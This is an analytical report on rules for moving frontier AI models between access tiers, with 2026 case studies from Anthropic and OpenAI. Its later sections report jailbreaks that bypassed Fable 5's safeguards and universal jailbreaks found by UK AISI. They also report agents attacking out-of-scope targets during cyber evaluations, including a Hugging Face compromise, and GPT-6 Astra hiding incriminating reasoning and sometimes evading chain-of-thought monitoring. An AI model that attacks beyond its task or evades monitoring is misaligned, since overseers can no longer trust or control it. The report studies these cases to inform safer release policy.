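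Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and no public evidence settles the matter. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, which would make interviews less informative. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help.

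The size of the teams limits what they can examine. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The first OpenAI assessments also cover different risks from the ones that usually decide a change of tier. Apollo, for example, will study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. That matters for internal use, but it won't show whether a member of the public can jailbreak the hosted service or whether the service fails closed when its classifier crashes. None of the reported terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a release.

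## Rules for turning the evidence into a decision

Even after reviewers confirm that a developer's evidence is sound, someone must decide whether it is enough to justify a particular move between tiers. Writing the rule for that decision in advance makes it harder to relax the standard when a launch date is close. Researchers have published several such rules, which combine evidence in different ways, but none supplies a full set of numerical limits.

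### Letting the strictest axis decide

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) sorts whole systems into three tiers, from open to restricted. Tier 1, AI for Learning, covers small models for education, which can have open weights and anonymous users. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, covers research and business systems, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use these systems, and the weights stay off public download sites.

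The model assigns a tier on each of four axes:

- Capability (*C*) depends on training compute, benchmark scores and tests of dangerous capabilities. The last of these should count most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3.
- Autonomy (*A*) measures how independently the system can act, on a scale from 0 to 4.
- Domain consequence (*D*) reflects how bad the worst outcome could be where people use the system, for example in aviation or biological design.
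- Usage and safety (*S*) covers the purpose for which the developer offers the system and how well its safeguards have held up in tests.

The system then gets the highest tier that any axis indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

If the developer hasn't demonstrated safety, or if testers have shown that the safeguards can be removed, the evaluator can hold the system one tier up until there is better evidence. A declared purpose can raise the tier but never lower it, so a company can't move a powerful agent into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid.

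Suppose a company wants to offer a coding agent to software developers. Its capability and declared use both indicate Tier 2, and its domain indicates Tier 1. But the agent can work for long periods and change outside systems on its own authority, which is autonomy level 3 and indicates Tier 3. The rule takes the highest of the four, max(2, 3, 1, 2) = 3, although their average is 2.

The company then changes the agent's tool permissions so that a person has to approve its work at checkpoints, which lowers its autonomy to level 2. Toh and Jain don't specify whether that level corresponds to Tier 2, but if it does, this one change lowers the result for the whole system to Tier 2. The company hasn't yet tested whether the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, so the evaluator holds the agent in Tier 3 until the company supplies a satisfactory result.

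MAIAM also limits the breadth of access, *X*, which runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous downloads):

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The limit *B* never rises as capability, autonomy or domain consequence increases, and it never falls as demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability, C_max, above which nobody should build or deploy a system on any terms. Toh and Jain also express the limit in terms of risk:

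B(C, A, D, S) = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

Here *R* is the expected harm, R_max is the most expected harm the regulator will tolerate, and *K* is the strength of the controls that remain at a given breadth of access. Wider access weakens the controls and so increases *R*. The regulator should allow the widest access that keeps *R* from exceeding R_max.

The Tier 2 description refers to "frontier thresholds" in the assignment criteria, but the criteria don't include them. There is also no value for R_max and no method for calculating *R* or *K*. Without these, two evaluators could follow the model faithfully and put the same system in different tiers. The rule for missing evidence also has a gap, because a Tier 3 system has no higher tier to be held in. The sensible reading is that the developer should keep it internal.

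Capability thresholds are hard to set, even for a developer with full access to its own models. OpenAI has proposed basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

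### Opening weights only after a demonstration of safety

*Beyond the Binary*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers for open-weight models. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer could let only verified researchers download it. UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to sensitive medical data, is one precedent. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should withhold the model.

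The tiers are "safety-anchored" because the developer has to show that a model is safe before opening it, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. This is the right burden of proof because nobody can reverse an open release, and the absence of a known catastrophe may only mean that attackers haven't yet used the model's capabilities.

Like MAIAM, the proposal sets no thresholds, leaving them to national AI safety institutes working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. It also lists verified downloads and sandboxes together, although only the sandbox stays under its operator's control. The sandbox should therefore be the first option for a model above the safety threshold.

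Without shared thresholds or a common test, developers can make opposite release decisions about models of similar general ability. The report illustrates this with two models from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open model R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, yet anyone could download it. The comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk.

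### A signed gate for each release

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, describes a release gate that a computer can check. The developer writes a manifest, a record that ties approval to exact versions of the model, system prompt, safety policy and tools. The manifest also states the access tier, the open findings and an expiry date. The system may go live only if all of these conditions hold:

- The manifest has a valid cryptographic signature and hasn't expired.
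- No blocking finding remains unresolved.
- Access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are all in place.
- In every risk domain *d*, the measured risk is no higher than the limit: q_d ≤ β_d.

Cyber misuse, chemical and biological misuse, violence, fraud, disinformation and harassment each have their own risk limit, so a very low fraud risk can't make up for a high biological one. A security approver and a safety approver must each sign independently. A material change to the system revokes its permission to run, and the developer then needs a new evaluation and new signatures.

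The gate also takes account of layers that fail together. Suppose two safeguards each miss 5% of harmful requests independently, except during a shared fault that disables both 1% of the time. Eslamimehr gives an upper limit on the rate at which both miss:

shared fault rate + (1 − shared fault rate) × product of the separate miss rates

In this case, the limit is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1.25%. A third safeguard with the same miss rate and the same shared fault would lower it only to about 1.01%. A developer that has to show a rate below 0.5% therefore has to remove the shared cause, for example by running the safeguards on separate infrastructure, because adding more layers with the same fault can't bring the limit below 1%. The manifest should include an estimate of how strongly the layers' failures are correlated.

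SAGE is a specification, and the services for signing, access control and rollback don't exist yet. Eslamimehr checked a simplified, eight-state model of the release process. In that model, a system could be live only if it met every condition, every breach led to containment or rollback, and an expired or altered manifest took the system offline. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but not that the detectors would work or that staff would respond in time. The specification also leaves developers to set the risk limits.

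### Required conditions and weighted scores

SAGE treats its conditions as required, so one failure is enough to block a release. The alternative is a weighted score, in which strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Eslamimehr uses such a score to compare models, though not to approve them:

score = 0.45 × safety + 0.25 × helpfulness + 0.15 × redirection + 0.15 × (1 − over-refusal)

Safety measures how little harmful help the model gives. Helpfulness measures the help it gives with harmless requests. Redirection is the quality of the safe alternatives it offers, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it refuses.

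| Model | Harmful help (0 is none) | Weighted score | Result with a required limit of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0333 | 0.929 | Fails |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0208 | 0.841 | Passes |

GPT-5.5 gave more harmful help but got the higher score because it was more useful and redirected users better. A weighted score can therefore hide the result that matters most for a release. The limit of 0.03 is only an illustration, and the data are too limited to rank the models because fewer than a third of the attempted gradings succeeded.

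The more conditions a model is required to meet, the more likely a safe model is to fail one by chance. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing the test in each of six domains, and the chances are independent, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one. The developer can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to repeat a narrowly failed test on a larger, fresh sample, but it shouldn't relax the limit after seeing the result. Weighted scores are still useful for choosing between configurations that have all met the required conditions.

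### Joining the evidence into a safety case

A gate only checks whether a system meets a list of conditions, while a safety case explains why meeting them makes the system safe enough. Following a British defence standard, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about applying them to frontier AI "nascent".

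A safety case applies to a specific deployment environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that deployment can mean anything from API access to publishing the weights. A case for API access doesn't carry over to published weights. The Google DeepMind paper distinguishes an inability case, which argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability, from a case that relies on safeguards. Because refusals rarely survive hostile fine-tuning, a developer who wants to publish weights will usually need an inability case that also holds for modified versions of the model.

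Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a case for a hosted assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. Its main claim is that the assistant doesn't increase the expected harm from a particular kind of misuse above a threshold, *T*. The hypothetical developer supports this claim in four steps:

1. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils for the time spent.
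2. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add, and the developer includes it in the results.
3. An "uplift model" converts the extra time into risk. It combines a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work with the amount of work novices are willing to do.
4. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. The remainder is the marginal risk, which has to stay below the threshold.

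The developer repeats the tests after launch and may need up to a month to correct a problem, so the forecast for one month ahead also has to stay below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 unit of harm a year. If the added risk is 0.5 and rising by 0.2 a month, the forecast is 0.7 and the assistant can stay open. If a new jailbreak raises the estimate to 0.8 and the monthly increase to 0.3, the forecast is 1.1. The developer then has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access at once, even though the current risk is below the threshold.

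The strength of the case depends on the claims beneath the main one, and the outline has 11 of these at the lowest level. For example, the red team has to be more capable on average than the novices it represents, and the model has to behave the same way in tests as in use. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 11 were true would be 57%. If one were false, the assistant could still be safe, but the argument would no longer establish that. Writing the claims out separately at least helps reviewers find the weakest one.

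The case depends heavily on the claim that the assistant poses no risk in the relevant class except by helping novices along one particular route. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the developer needs separate evidence about professional teams. They also exclude open-weight releases.

Their developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. Under a strict reading of SAGE, each update would need a full evaluation and two new signatures, which could delay urgent fixes. As a workable compromise, the approvers could authorise the update process itself. Routine patches could then go live after automatic regression tests, while a new tool, a relaxed filter or a wider tier would still count as a material change.

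OpenAI has begun to adopt the approach for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, so they don't determine when a component may change tier.

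Their approval procedure would still suit such a decision. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A veto works like a required condition, because the other reviewers' support can't outweigh one reviewer's serious objection. But these reviewers all work for the developer, so their approval doesn't replace an outside review.

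### Why irreversible moves need stronger evidence

A simple calculation shows how much reversibility matters. Suppose a release brings a total benefit *B*. There is a probability *p* that the evidence for its safety is wrong, in which case the release causes harm *h* per day for *T* days. (*T* here is a length of time, not a tier or a risk threshold.) The expected harm is *p* × *h* × *T*. The release is worthwhile on average only if the benefit is larger:

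B > p × h × T, so p < B/(hT)

The table compares a hosted release that the developer can close after five days with a release of weights that causes harm for 500 days. The units are arbitrary.

| | Hosted release | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit, *B* | 500 | 500 |
| Harm per day if the evidence is wrong, *h* | 500 | 500 |
| Days of harm, *T* | 5 | 500 |
| Total harm if the evidence is wrong | 2,500 | 250,000 |
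| Highest tolerable chance of error | 20% | 0.2% |

If the benefit and daily harm are equal, an error that lasts 100 times as long is 100 times less tolerable. This result depends on several assumptions.

The two releases may not bring equal benefits, because open weights allow private use and independent research that a hosted service may not. If open weights brought ten times the benefit, their tolerable chance of error would rise to 2%, still a tenth of the figure for the hosted release. The formula also counts the full benefit even when the evidence turns out to be wrong. If a wrong decision brought no benefit, the limit would be B/(B + hT), or about 17% for the hosted release and 0.2% for open weights.

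Daily harm may also vary. For published weights, *T* runs until the release no longer adds harm, which may happen once other models offer the same capability. A developer with good reason to expect this within 50 days could justify a limit of 2%.

The formula also treats a 1-in-500 chance of losing 250,000 units as equal to a certain loss of 500. Most people would want more caution if the larger loss meant mass casualties. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly accounts for permanence by including "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for tracking a capability. The company has since started rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Harm can be permanent even when a release isn't. A developer can close a hosted model within an hour but can't undo a death the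 model has already contributed to, so a short *T* doesn't make a release safe if *h* is very large.

Estimating *p*, the chance that the whole argument is wrong, is the hardest part. This is not the same as the failure rate in one test, so an irreversible move calls for different kinds of evidence from independent teams, as well as larger tests.

### Triggers for restriction and conditions for reopening

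The same reasoning supports a lower standard of evidence for a temporary restriction. Suppose the release in the example brings 1 unit of benefit a day for 500 days. Each day of a pause loses that unit but prevents 500 units of harm if the danger is real, so a pause is worthwhile if the chance of real danger exceeds 0.2%. The true threshold would be higher, because repeated interruptions also harm people who depend on the service.

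OpenAI's monitoring rules show how a trigger can work under uncertainty. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the company's safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the affected activity, even without proof that the model has done anything wrong.

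Resuming work required more evidence than pausing it. OpenAI assessed each paused workload before letting it continue, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the model's behaviour and the new safeguards in smaller runs. These rules concern research and training, but a developer could likewise require more evidence to widen access than to restrict it. SAGE does so explicitly. Its software may lower a tier, disable tools or restore an approved version without waiting for a person, but it can't change its own limits or approve a release, and reopening access requires a new manifest.

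The limit for reopening should also be stricter than the limit that triggered the restriction. If a service closes when its forecast risk reaches 1 and reopens at 0.99, random variation could close it again the next day. Requiring a forecast below 0.7, for example, would prevent this. The developer should publish the conditions for reopening when it imposes the restriction, because a temporary restriction without them can easily become permanent.

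### Concentrated power and slower defenders

Restricting the strongest models leaves a few companies and governments in control of them, as Toh and Jain acknowledge. Independent researchers lose the chance to inspect the models, smaller firms become dependent on a competitor's service, and speakers of neglected languages may be unable to adapt a model to their needs. *Beyond the Binary* raises the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

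Restricting a component may hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders will wait for approval while criminals use stolen access or a less protected model. If another developer publishes comparable weights, the restriction mainly affects people who follow the rules.

A developer can withhold weights and still give many people access to the capability. Vetted security teams can use a hosted model to find flaws, and auditors can inspect it under supervision. If approval is quick and affordable, this answers much of the objection that withholding weights hurts defenders. It answers less of the objection that withholding weights concentrates power, since the host still chooses who gets access and can take it away.

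Toh and Jain therefore propose that independent bodies set the tier criteria. That would stop a developer from using safety as an excuse to exclude competitors, but a national body might favour its own country's companies. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help, as would expiry dates on restrictions, which would force the body to renew its evidence or reopen access. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that commercial competition also limits the concentration of power, and that common standards would prevent careful companies from being put at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in that argument because it is one of the few companies that would hold the restricted models.

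Some restrictions are still useful even though other open models exist. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, but expect restrictions to make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive. Their argument depends on marginal risk, so it is persuasive for a model well ahead of the open alternatives but weak for one that adds little to them.

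The calculation should also include the benefit lost by delaying release. Suppose 30 more days of testing would cut the chance of error from 0.2% to 0.1%, and each day of delay loses 1 unit of benefit, for a total of 30. For the hosted release, the extra testing would prevent an expected 2.5 units of harm (0.001 × 500 × 5), so waiting isn't worthwhile. For the published weights, it would prevent 250 units, so waiting is worthwhile. Defenders therefore have a strong case for quick access to a well-monitored hosted model, but a much weaker one for early release of its weights.

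### Evidence for each type of move

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence for both open and closed models. Until such standards exist, developers have to combine the available rules and tests themselves. The table does this, but it is not a published standard. Every condition under "Evidence required" must be met, so strength in one can't offset a failure in another.

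| Move | Evidence required | Who should check it | What should block or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use to vetted hosted access | Bypass and fault tests of the full system; working safeguards on every route; a rehearsed rollback | Separate safety and security approvers, with a limited outside audit | An unprotected route, or a severe bypass without a repair |
| Vetted to public hosted access | The same tests at public load and against skilled, persistent attackers; a forecast of marginal risk below a stated limit | Outside reviewers who can repeat some of the tests | A forecast that reaches the limit before the developer could respond |
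| Hosted access to gated download | Worst-case removal tests; proof that recipients can protect the files; an assessment of the harm from a leak | Reviewers with full access to the model before release | Severe harm if one recipient leaks the weights |
| Any tier to open weights | An inability case that covers modified versions; a dated comparison with named alternatives; several independent kinds of evidence | Reviewers with full access to the model and time to run new tests | Any unresolved severe risk, since reversal is impossible |
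| Publishing a classifier | A comparison of attackers with and without a copy | Testers who didn't build the classifier | A large advantage for attackers with a copy, unless the developer's own service uses a different classifier |
| Publishing how a jailbreak works | A confirmed repair on every route; warnings to other affected developers; removal of harmful answers and working prompts | Someone who didn't build the repair | Serious added risk from downloaded models that nobody can repair |
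| Restricting access | A credible sign of severe harm or of a failed safeguard | Automatic monitoring or the engineer on duty, with a prompt review | Evidence that the alarm was false |
| Reopening access | A known cause; successful tests against the original failure and close variants; a new approval | A senior person and a tester who didn't build the repair | A repeat of the failure, or a forecast above the stricter reopening limit |

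## Access decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared

Several access decisions from 2026 can be measured against these criteria. The best-documented decisions involve models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill that both defenders and attackers want.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A broad bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have given the public the capabilities that Anthropic reserved for those partners.

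Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report and, on 12 June, issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

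Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, describes a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

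That is quick for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but the cut-off was much broader than the government had demanded. A host can narrow access only by attributes it has already verified. A developer that might have to exclude users by nationality, employer or profession therefore needs to collect that information before launch, or accept that any such restriction will apply to everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for assessing their AI users' nationality.

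### The government's reasons and the objections

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models' safeguards against misuse. Anthropic says that the directive gave no details of the concern, and that by the evening of 12 June officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

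An executive order of 2 June, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, had just set up what The Next Web (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, along with a clearinghouse in which federal agencies handle software vulnerabilities together. But the framework was still unfinished on 26 June, when OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". The government instead used export controls against Fable 5. Anthropic had no details of the concern, so it couldn't know what it had to prove.

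Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't force the recall of a commercial model. The company said that applying that standard to every leading developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar objection from outside. It argues that companies need to know in advance which standards they must meet, and warns of regulatory capture that would let only a few models through. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, is on Amazon's board.

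These objections are more persuasive against the process than against the decision to intervene, since a credible report of a failed safeguard can justify a short pause. Anthropic says it had confirmed by 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws. A government laboratory could probably have repeated that comparison within days, but the suspension of Fable 5 lasted almost three weeks.

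### The evidence for Fable 5's return

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the less protected model, to a select group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Restoring it before Fable 5 makes sense if the main worry was unknown users, since Anthropic knew who these organisations were. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

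Anthropic's strongest argument was that the marginal risk was low. It reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could also find the flaws in the Amazon report, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration exploit for one of them. Its 12 June statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. If the comparison is right, the demonstrated results gave attackers nothing new and would rank lowest on the severity scale Anthropic has since drafted.

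But the comparison covers only the flaws in that report. It doesn't show what the same technique would produce on harder targets, where Fable 5's underlying model should do better than the others. Anthropic says the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos 5. To confirm this, an outside team would have to apply the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can do.

The second piece of evidence was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. That figure doesn't cover other attacks on Fable 5. Anthropic also says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company's post doesn't give a sample size, a false-alarm rate or results for close variants of the technique.

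When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. This is milder than a refusal, but the user still gets a weaker model. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable 5 was censoring basic biology questions and was more restrictive about coding.

Anthropic's post says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, also tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber goes further and reports that CAISI verified the 99% result. The verdict is a strange reason for reopening access, because it applies equally to the safeguards running when the government ordered the suspension. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the directive. A published account of its tests would let outsiders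 judge both the company and the government.

Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. CNAS had already reported that UK AISI had jailbroken the model. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but Anthropic's post doesn't include a threshold for deciding this.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

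OpenAI instead relaxes some safeguards for people it has checked, through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it announced on 5 February 2026 alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The user may want to repair the code or attack someone who runs it. A classifier given only the request can't distinguish these aims, so OpenAI also collects evidence about the person.

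Individuals must pass identity checks, including a government ID check, through the verification company Persona. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations provide information about their security work and intended use. Individual users must also sign in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to take over a verified account. Biometric Update gave the deadline as 1 September, but OpenAI's help pages later listed 1 October for existing users.

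OpenAI's programme has grown from a pilot into several tiers. In April, it was being expanded to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Levels above standard access | Most restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Verified individuals; invited teams | More permissive models for invited teams |
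| 14 April | Further tiers for users who authenticate themselves as defenders | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| 7 May | Relaxed safeguards on GPT-5.5; a separate model for specialised work | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Late November | Daybreak Blue; Daybreak Red; separate approval for one model | GPT-6 Cyber |

The tiers differ mainly in their safeguards and much less in underlying capability. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to refuse less and didn't intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. At the middle tier, classifiers block fewer requests for work such as analysing malware, assessing flaws and checking repairs, but still block requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

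OpenAI illustrates its access levels with a published flaw in web software. By default, GPT-5.5 declines to write a working demonstration of the flaw and offers defensive tools instead. With trusted access, it writes the demonstration for a test server but won't use it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepares the live test. In May, OpenAI described the top level as suitable for authorised attack exercises and controlled checks of whether a flaw is exploitable. A June version of OpenAI's help page added exploit development.

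The tiers are currently called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Red is for organisations and covers advanced security assessments. According to OpenAI's help pages, approval alone doesn't relax the safeguards. An administrator has to enable the access for particular users or projects, and it must then be switched on for the request. Approved customers may not use it in products for their own customers. These limits leave fewer routes to the less protected configuration, which also makes them easier to test in full.

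### What a check on the user cannot show

An identity check doesn't show what an account holder will do, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". If 1 in 1,000 approved users intended harm, a programme with 3,000 users would contain about three such users, whom the remaining safeguards and monitoring would have to stop.

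The check also doesn't show whether a particular job is authorised. In OpenAI's example of a live test, the user supplies the address, but the example includes no proof that the user may attack it. OpenAI says that broader access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission. Monitoring can help, but OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns of limits on access where the company can't see how customers use a model. This can happen when OpenAI has agreed to keep none of a customer's data, or when the customer uses the model through another company's platform.

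Vetting a user does not show how the model will behave. An honest security engineer may give an agent a permitted task, and the agent may still attack something outside the task's scope. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol for this by giving it very difficult hacking exercises and placing tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, the model tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests. Vetting the engineer would not have changed that figure, so a developer needs to test the relaxed model separately before opening a vetted tier.

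Little public evidence of this kind exists for the early expansions. OpenAI said in April that its safeguards reduced cyber risk enough for broad deployment of its current models, and that more permissive models needed tighter limits. Two days after announcing GPT-5.4-Cyber, it reported in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it had given CAISI and UK AISI access to evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards. They are good choices as reviewers, but the announcement contains no results.

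Identity checks can also fail. OpenAI's troubleshooting page says that the company corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their holders to reapply. Removing access was the safe response. The page doesn't say how many accounts were affected, how long the fault lasted or whether it had let in people who should have failed the check. A developer that relies on identity checks should therefore test them by injecting faults, as it would test a classifier.

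### GPT-5.6 Sol's limited preview

On 26 June, the day the government approved Mythos 5's partial return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. It had planned a broader launch, but the government asked it to start with a limited preview. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 government-approved organisations, and The Next Web reports that officials approved customers one at a time. The outlet calls this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model with a government-managed access list, which goes beyond the voluntary review in the June executive order.

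TechSpot reports that the request followed concerns at two White House offices that advise the president on cybersecurity and on science and technology. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and other malicious actors could use the model. TechSpot found the criteria for joining unclear.

OpenAI published more about its own testing. It reports in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Outside specialists also attacked the model. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework.

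The amount of compute OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks measures its effort, but not how often an attacker would succeed. According to Penligent, UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks before launch.

The preview's second purpose, a sensible one, was to find out whether the safeguards would interrupt legitimate work. Twenty organisations can reveal common false alarms, but hand-picked, trusted partners are a poor sample of the attackers a public service will meet. OpenAI objected to government approval as a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Neither OpenAI nor the government had published a result the preview had to achieve before the wider release.

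### GPT-6 Astra

The steps leading up to OpenAI's next major release, Astra, were clearer. On 7 August, while the model was still in development, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and said that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model's capabilities.

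Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published this definition before it tested Astra, so the result could not have influenced the threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached the level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser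 and a hardened operating system.

The evidence that the safeguards are sufficient is less complete. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures appear to measure only the model's own refusals, and outer classifiers should stop some of the requests it doesn't refuse. The post doesn't give the share that gets past all the layers together, which would be the most useful figure for a release decision.

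Astra never tried to reach the tempting targets in the test where Sol had tried 56% of the time. OpenAI based this test on an incident in which its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra's result is encouraging, but the post doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the true rate. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

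OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. This safeguard became weaker as capability rose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

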